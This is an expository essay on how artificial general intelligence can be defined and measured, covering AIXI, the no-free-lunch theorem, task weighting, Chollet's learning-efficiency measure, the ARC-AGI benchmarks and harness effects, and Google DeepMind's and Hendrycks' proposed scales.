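The same trick works against AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, weights them as in the formula, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. If it starts with weights from the bad machine, it will press left to avoid hell, unless the reward it expects from pressing left is already close to zero. If Leike and Hutter replace pressing left with the worst behavior they can find, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine falls as close to the minimum as they like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

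AIXI cannot recover from its bad start, because an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, and the rewards AIXI gets for pressing left are what it would expect whether or not hell existed. A system that only makes predictions, by contrast, sees what happens next even when it predicted something else, so a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of mistakes.

It is hard to exclude such a machine for being contrived, because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the chosen machine have a short translator on some reference machine, but notes that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine, for which it offers no natural candidate. A preference for simple machines would not exclude all the bad ones either. "Always press left" is a very short rule, so a machine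 built around it need be only slightly more complicated than an ordinary one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Someone who distrusts these weights might prefer to weight every task equally, which is possible if the number of tasks is finite. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that with equal weights, any two search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems of a given size. A related result applies to learning from examples.

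Suppose there are three boxes in a row, and each either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Ann, Bob and Carol each take a turn at the same boxes and may open two. All three open the left box first. Ann then always opens the middle one. Bob opens the middle one if the left box had a coin, and otherwise the right one. Carol does the opposite of Bob. Over the eight arrangements, each finds an average of one coin, because knowing what is in the left box doesn't help predict what is in the other two.

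If whoever filled the boxes always treated the left and middle ones alike, only four arrangements would remain. Bob would then do best, finding 1.25 coins on average, while Ann would still find 1 and Carol would find 0.75. Carol's method would be the best if the left and middle boxes always differed.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every arrangement is equally likely, which is a poor description of the real world. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white pictures made of 100 rows of 100 dots, and nearly all of them look like television static. If all were equally likely, someone who had seen 9,999 of the dots would still have no idea about the last one, and nobody could learn anything. In real pictures, neighbouring dots usually match because the world contains objects with surfaces. A learner can also use many other regularities, such as that a cup left on a table tends to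 stay there.

The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine that does well at every task people are likely to give it. It also doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the measure's weights favour environments with patterns. But it does show that no learner can do well at every task in every possible world, so anyone who calls a machine general has to assume something about which tasks it will be given.

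### Two agents and two sets of weights

Changing how tasks are weighted can reverse the ranking of two agents, as with the two systems compared earlier at chess and clearing tables. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on board games and 0.2 on household tasks, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A ranks higher if board games carry more weight, and B ranks higher if household tasks do.

| Weight on board games | Weight on household tasks | A's combined score | B's combined score |
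|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

A ranks ahead of B if board games get more than half the weight, and behind B if they get less. Even if every task gets equal weight, the result depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the list consists of chess, Go, draughts, backgammon and clearing a table, equal weights give board games 0.8 of the total.

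Legg and Hutter's formula would probably give A a far higher score, because it treats tasks as more important when a shorter program can describe them. The rules of a board game fit into a short program, but a program for household tasks has to describe solid objects, liquids and other people. If the household program were only 100 bits longer, the games would count about 10^30 times as much, a weighting that few people who want help with housework would accept.

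Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent C that scored 0.95 on board games and 0.7 on household tasks would beat both A and B under any weighting. People who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree that one system is more general than another if the first is at least as good at everything.

### Whether AGI is undefined until someone names the weights

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the tasks, how much each one counts, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. The resources include time, memory, computing power, practice and outside tools. Majumdar then defines AGI relative to these choices, with nine conditions that include competence at most of the tasks, transfer from some tasks to others and robustness to small changes.

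Majumdar's main claim, that whether a system is AGI depends on the weights, is correct but follows almost immediately from the definition. The proof needs only one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly, with all the weight put on one or the other. Leike and Hutter had already proved the much more surprising result that the ranking can change even when everybody agrees to count all computable environments and to favour the simple ones.

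Two of the other theorems are broader than their proofs justify. According to the first, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make a system stop being AGI. But the change has to be big enough to push the system's failures above the permitted rate. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent, someone would have to shift just over 4 per cent of the weight to tasks it fails. According to the second, a system isn't robust if a disturbance harms its performance on any share of the tasks, however small. This holds only if the definition of robustness allows no failures. If it allows 5 per cent and the disturbance harms performance on 1 per cent, the system passes.

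Majumdar also applies two established results. One, from information theory, limits how far a system's average score on the tasks it has practised can differ from its average score on all tasks of that kind. The limit concerns how reliable the evidence of transfer is, so it doesn't show that transfer itself must be small. The other, Rice's theorem of 1953, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Majumdar concludes that nobody can write a perfect test for AGI, and that no system can reliably certify itself. Rice's theorem probably doesn't apply to agents with a strict time limit, because a tester could run them until the time was up. Even if it does apply, engineers can't write a perfect detector of software bugs either, yet they can still show that particular programs work.

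The new part is therefore mainly the nine conditions and the requirement to name resources along with tasks. That requirement is useful, since a system that needs a year and enormous amounts of energy to clear a table is not competent in any ordinary sense. But "undefined" is too strong for a claim that leaves the exact weights open. For example, someone can say that system A is ahead of system B under every weighting that gives board games more than half the weight. Majumdar's framework permits such a claim if the speaker specifies the range of weightings.

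### Taking the weights from the economy

One way to weight tasks by how much people care about them is to use what they pay for. Under one such definition, AGI is a system that can do a large majority, perhaps 90 per cent, of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average human professional, with very little instruction. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, considers this the most defensible definition of AGI but still rejects it.

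Togelius objects that technology keeps changing which tasks are economically important. Monks used to copy manuscripts and typesetters used to lay out pages, but hardly anybody now earns a living from either. He jokes that, by the economic definition, civilisation has already reached AGI several times. But the definition requires a single system to do most of the economically important work, and the printing press, for example, could not also check spelling.

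The problem of changing tasks remains. If AGI means doing 90 per cent of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, the term will mean something else a year later. If it also covers every task that will ever become valuable, nobody can test for it, because nobody knows what those tasks will be. Togelius also rejects broader definitions. He argues that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that can solve every possible problem in a fixed time. His conclusion is right, but the theorem concerns averages, and a better reason is that some problems cannot be solved by any program. A definition based on human thinking would have to specify whether falling in love, tying shoelaces and making a carbonara count as thinking.

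He concludes that AGI cannot be defined and that people should name the particular abilities they mean. The advice is good, but the argument shows only that no single definition will satisfy everyone forever. Economists have a similar problem measuring inflation, because what people buy changes over the decades. They measure the price of a fixed basket of goods and update the basket from time to time. A list of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025 would also go out of date, but a forecast based on it would still have a clear meaning, and people could check it later.

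### Whether people are general

If no system can be good at everything, people can't be either, and yet most definitions of AGI take human intelligence as the model of generality. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, attacked this assumption on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun's argument has roughly these steps:

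1. People are good at a limited range of tasks and bad at others, such as chess.
2. A general intelligence would not be limited in this way.
3. So human intelligence is specialised, and only seems general to people.
4. "General intelligence" is supposed to mean intelligence at the human level.
5. So the term makes no sense.

Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. His own argument runs as follows:

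1. Any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from.
2. A system is still general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, as a Turing machine could in theory.
3. Brains and the large AI models of today are approximate Turing machines.
4. So brains are extremely general.

LeCun supports his first step by saying that people lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves in chess. That explains why they play worse than computers, but generality depends on how many kinds of task someone can take on. People can play chess even though their ancestors didn't evolve to do so. Hassabis emphasized this point, and found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

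His argument from Turing machines is much weaker. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is an approximate Turing machine too, and could run any program given enough time and extra memory, but somebody else would have to write the program. People are more general than a Commodore 64 because they can often work out for themselves how to do something new, and the comparison with Turing machines doesn't explain how.

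LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, their finite memory, time and attention confine them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots. LeCun made a similar point in India that month, saying that people can imagine only the problems they can understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*).

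The limits are real, but this standard is too strict to be useful. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, like the pictures of static, so even a machine a billion times more capable than a person would solve only a tiny fraction of them. Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems must specialise. He and LeCun seem to agree about what people can do and disagree only about whether a wide but limited range of abilities should be called "general".

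### A proposed replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They argue that a definition must be feasible, so that somebody could in principle build the system; consistent, so that anything called general really is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

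The demand for feasibility is reasonable for an engineering goal but not for a scale. Engineers measure an engine's efficiency as the percentage of its heat that it turns into work, even though no engine can reach 100%. Legg and Hutter offered a scale, so it doesn't matter that no machine could reach the top. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't apply to the way the scale weights tasks. They also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks, but tasks don't always need separate shares of energy. A child who learns long addition can do any number of sums without learning each one. The argument is stronger for tasks with little in common because, as they point out, training a system on one can make it worse at another.

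The consistency criterion is unfair because it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. If "general" has to mean "able to do everything", a definition that covers fewer tasks is inconsistent and one that covers every task is infeasible, so no definition of general intelligence could meet both criteria. Of the seven entries in their table of failed definitions, four fail for inconsistency and two for infeasibility. In everyday use, "general" doesn't have to mean "able to do everything", since a general hospital is still general if it sends some patients to specialists elsewhere.

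It is fair to require that we can assess whether a system meets a definition of AGI, and many definitions fail this requirement. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. This has an advantage over definitions that require a system to have every skill at once, because a system with limited resources could learn each skill when somebody needs it.

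But the proposal still has the weighting problem. Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to decide whether a task's usefulness depends on economic value, social agreement or something else. They also treat speed of learning as a clear measure, although it too varies from task to task. If one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new household task in a month, while another takes a week to learn each, which one adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets.

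## Intelligence as speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system learns. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had already given this idea a more exact form. He wanted to separate what a system can do from how it came to be able to do it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

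### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's developers did, or by supplying unlimited practice. He describes a program that stores every situation it encounters in a video game along with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the program will play well even though it can only copy.

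His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as far as they like by adding knowledge or practice.
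2. Such additions need not help the system with any other task.
3. Intelligence is what allows a system to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for.
4. So skill at a known task doesn't measure intelligence.

The first premise holds for a game, where practice is easy to get, but not for every task. Chollet himself cites work in which 30 million examples were not enough for a system to learn to drive by imitation. The more varied a task's situations are, the more training a system needs to become skilled at it, so skill at a very open-ended task is better evidence of intelligence than skill at Dota 2.

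Skill at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game, than in a machine like Deep Blue. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to its engineers. The program is only a record of their thinking, like a mathematician's written proof.

### Chollet's formula in words

The formula has four main ingredients: scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

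Scope is the set of tasks on which a system is judged, with a value attached to each. Chollet thinks people are intelligent only over a limited scope. For example, they are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow at finding the longest route. He accepts that the choice of scope and values is subjective, so his definition doesn't solve the problem of how to weight tasks.

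Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts practising. Chollet measures priors by program length, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long, but someone with access to the untrained system could specify it in 800. The system's priors for that task are then 0.2.

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while practising. A game that only repeats what the system has already learned adds nothing. But if the system fails to learn something and encounters it again, the formula counts that information again, so a slow learner's experience can add up to more than 1.

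Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the untrained system with the simplest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "no" and 0.15 labelled "yes". The simplest rule is to say yes to anything above zero, which fails if −0.1 turns out to be a yes. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right, although the program would be longer.

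For each task, the formula multiplies the task's value by the level of skill and the generalisation difficulty, then divides by priors plus experience. It averages the results over the learner's possible courses of practice, penalising those that fail, and over all the tasks in the scope. If two learners reach the same skill on a task, both with priors of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, the one that needs experience of 0.3 gets 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1, before multiplying by value and skill. The one that needs experience of 1.8 gets 0.5/(0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25.

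Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. The formula also ignores computing time. A very short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice. Chollet suggests that others could add time, energy and risk to the formula.

Chollet's measure also gives no credit for some scientific discoveries. Suppose a learner finds the simplest law that fits all the recorded positions of the planets, and the law correctly predicts their future positions. Most people would call that highly intelligent. But the simplest rule for the past was good enough for the future, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and the learner gets no credit. Chollet wanted to exclude mere curve-fitting, but his measure also excludes cases where finding the right curve is difficult.

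*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, an elderly doctor might diagnose rare diseases brilliantly but now learn new things slowly. Under Chollet's definition, the diagnoses are the product of earlier intelligence. Many people would say the doctor is intelligent now, and a hospital would prefer the doctor to a quick learner who knew no medicine. Chollet claims only that his definition gives researchers something useful to aim at, not that it is the one true definition.

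### A hundred games against a hundred thousand

Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain rating at a game after 100 games while the other takes 100,000. They would then score about the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. It isn't necessarily a thousand times more intelligent, because many of the second learner's games may have contained nothing new.

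If the first learner is a person and the second a machine, they almost certainly didn't start with the same knowledge. An adult beginner has a brain shaped by evolution, has spent decades handling objects and dealing with other people, and may read a book that condenses thousands of earlier games.

One way to account for evolution is to count every ancestor's life as a trial. There have been vastly more than 100,000 of these lives, so people would come out as extremely slow learners. Chollet instead counts the result, which is the useful knowledge a person is born with. He thinks this knowledge is fairly modest, because evolution can encode in DNA only what affects survival and stays the same over very long periods. The human genome has about three billion letters worth two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, none of which encodes the rules of chess.

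Counting the result makes more sense for predicting how quickly a learner will pick up its next task, since that depends on what it knows now and not on what it took to acquire that knowledge. Counting the process is more useful for estimating how much computing it would take to produce such a learner from nothing.

The same choice arises with a language model, which has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. We can treat that training like evolution, so that the model comes to a new game as a beginner, or like schooling, so that all the relevant text counts as experience. The formula gives different results for the two, because it can count the same information many times as experience but only once as prior knowledge. Treating the training as prior knowledge also lowers the generalisation difficulty, since the system then starts with more of the solution. Chollet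 advises comparing only systems with similar priors, and counting how much experience each needs to reach the same level on the same tasks.

### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet designed a test on these lines, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It assumes only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second.

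In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The solver first has to see the coloured squares as two objects, then notice that only the red one has moved. If it moves three squares right in the first pair, the rule could be "move red three squares right". But if it moves five squares down in the next pair, the solver needs a rule that covers both, such as "move red until it touches blue". The solver then applies this rule to a new grid, choosing the size of the answer grid and drawing it from scratch. The original version allowed three attempts, and an answer with a single wrong square failed.

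In 2020 the best of 913 teams in a public competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. By 2024 the best entries solved a little over half, helped by further training on each puzzle during the test.

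ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Some of the gap between the competition winner and Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 comes from resources, because competition entries ran under tight limits, as *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes.

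ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 unfamiliar games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a square. There are no instructions, so the player must discover the goal as well as the rules. Quick reflexes don't help, because nothing moves until the player acts.

The score depends on how many actions a machine needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divides that by the number the machine used, and squares the result. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human figure gets 25 per cent for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4 per cent, and the attempt ends beyond that point. Later levels count for more.

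Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

Language models at first scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at the launch in March 2026 with 0.37 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25. In the revised results of April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent and Gemini had 0.40, so the ranking meant little at such low scores. A small purpose-built network had scored 12.58 per cent on the three hidden games of a preview in 2025, mostly by learning which actions would change the picture and trying those.

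The language models then improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent three months later, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

### How the harness changes the score

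Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each picture, passes on its actions and determines what information it retains between turns. The Standard harness retains only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also retains the model's hidden reasoning, and uses a feature called compaction to condense the conversation when it gets too long.

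| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness made more difference than changing the amount of reasoning. With the Standard harness, Astra is like someone who forgets their thoughts after every move and has to rely on a notepad, so the test measures note-taking as well as learning. The people in ARC Prize's study had no notepad but could remember their thoughts, so the Provider Adapter is probably closer to the conditions they played under. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it.

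TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. But its headline goes too far, because the model must account for much of Astra's success. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes testing Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol scored 38.3 per cent with these features, still far behind Astra. (A rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent would be nearly fivefold, so the tripling in the title may refer to a different set of games.)

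A much more serious problem is that a harness can also contain strategies written by people. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied the skill at some games themselves, which is what Chollet warned about. ARC Prize originally planned to use no harness for official scores. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but anything made for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses.

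### Why the scores rose so fast

The simplest explanation is that the models became better at learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

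This is strong evidence about experience within a game, but the score leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula counts as priors. It also leaves out the thinking between actions. Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Targeted training could therefore explain part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle given only as numbers. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions didn't mention them.

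ARC-AGI-3's games are harder to prepare for because the private ones are deliberately different from the public examples. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with Opus 5 having practiced on games similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but one small benchmark can't show what Anthropic trained it on, and it isn't direct evidence about Astra.

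The tests may also have measured less than their designers intended. Chollet warned in 2019 that his hopes for ARC were "highly speculative" and might fail, as earlier hopes for chess had, particularly if unintelligent shortcuts turned up. ARC Prize wants each new version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a low score at launch partly reflects a search for tasks that current models can't do. The gap between human and model scores therefore doesn't measure how far models are from people in general, and later models that close it may have overcome only one particular weakness.

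All three explanations probably contributed. Astra's results are good evidence that it learns this kind of game from very little play. They are much weaker evidence that it could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which is how ARC Prize defines AGI. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

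The test also doesn't measure learning that lasts from one game to the next. Someone who has played fifty of these games will probably be better prepared for the fifty-first. Astra keeps its notes from level to level within a game but starts the next game without them, and its internal numbers stay the same throughout.

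## Defining AGI by comparison with people

ARC Prize bases its standard on how people play, and most definitions of AGI also compare machines with people. But people's abilities vary widely. In Finnish, for example, the standard could be someone who knows a little of the language, a court interpreter in Helsinki or Finland's best novelist. Anyone who defines AGI as "human level" therefore has to decide which people to compare the machine with, on which tasks and with what tools, and whether physical skill counts.

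### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The game tests only conversation, and because the messages are typed, the players' bodies don't matter. In March 2025, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, researchers there found that judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual person.

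That result is a reason to distrust the test. A machine can't be more human than a person, so the judges must have relied on signs of humanity that the machine could produce better than people could. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. Turing may not have meant it as a test of general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, notes that Turing asked whether machines can think, and used the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

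### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open whether "most" is measured by number of jobs or by pay. Suppose a town has 60 people who cook, clean and build for £20,000 a year each, and 40 who work at computers for £80,000 each. A machine that outperformed all 40 computer workers would cover 40 per cent of the town's jobs but 73 per cent of its pay. It would count as AGI by pay, even if it did no physical work, but not by number of jobs.

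The charter's wording therefore doesn't settle whether physical skill counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since companies close divisions for many reasons.

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. This compares the AI with people who do the job with their usual tools. In early 2026, Todd thought AI clearly hadn't met this standard.

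Morris and colleagues object that an economic measure of AGI may miss abilities that have no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that it seems to require somebody to deploy the system, which the law might forbid. The second objection isn't decisive, because an employer could compare a machine with staff in a trial without giving it the job.

The amount of money an AI makes is a much worse measure of general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a 2024 press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it can make $1 million within a few months, but a program that only traded shares might manage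 this.

### Google DeepMind's levels

According to Scientific American, OpenAI head Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed a scale for rating systems by their performance and by whether they are narrow or general. Level 0 is for things that involve no AI, such as calculator software.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
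|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

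These ratings date from September 2023. A later version of the paper renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept the ratings unchanged, so the table does not cover the systems of 2026.

The scale makes some disputes easier to understand. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues place that claim at level 1 and OpenAI's definition at level 4, so someone could accept the claim and still deny that any machine had met OpenAI's definition.

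The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For example, the comparison group for writing English is people who are literate and fluent in it. This makes the standard far stricter than "human level" suggests. A Competent AGI must equal the typical skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including matching typical translators, accountants and programmers at their own work. No person can do that. "Skilled" is also vague. In chess, the median player is weak if everyone who knows the rules counts as skilled, and much stronger if only tournament players do.

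Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are inconsistent too. But they also say a tester can show that a system isn't an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The two rules conflict if a system fails a handful of ordinary tasks and passes thousands of others.

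They also leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. A fair test of a self-driving car, for instance, might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. They say physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They allow that a machine may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks, in which case a body would help it reach AGI without being part of the definition.

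*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) is a more detailed plan from Google DeepMind. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing machines under the same conditions as a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each machine would then receive a percentile for each faculty instead of one overall score.

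Burnell and colleagues use a much broader comparison group than the skilled adults of the earlier paper, which makes the standard easier to meet. But reaching the median in all ten faculties is still harder than it sounds. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe a machine that reaches the median in every faculty as matching at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together.

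The profiles in their paper are hypothetical because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning and attention. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build such tests.

Burnell and colleagues would test each system together with its built-in tools, since developers often don't reveal where the model ends and the tools begin. They admit that this can spoil a test. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't solve this problem.

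### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...", and they have published scores for real systems. They score ten broad abilities, worth up to 10 points each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. This theory is a catalogue of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of research on correlations between mental tests.

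| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The 10 points for each ability cover several narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored 7, with 2 of the 4 points for induction, none for adaptation and full points for the rest.

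Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let anyone judge whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Because the score doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, it is harder for a developer to train a system on the answers. But two careful graders could reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between systems may mean little.

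The website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition lists scores for only these two models. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so 57 per cent no longer describes the best systems. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory if it had suitable supporting software, but doubted it would reach 100 per cent on every ability.

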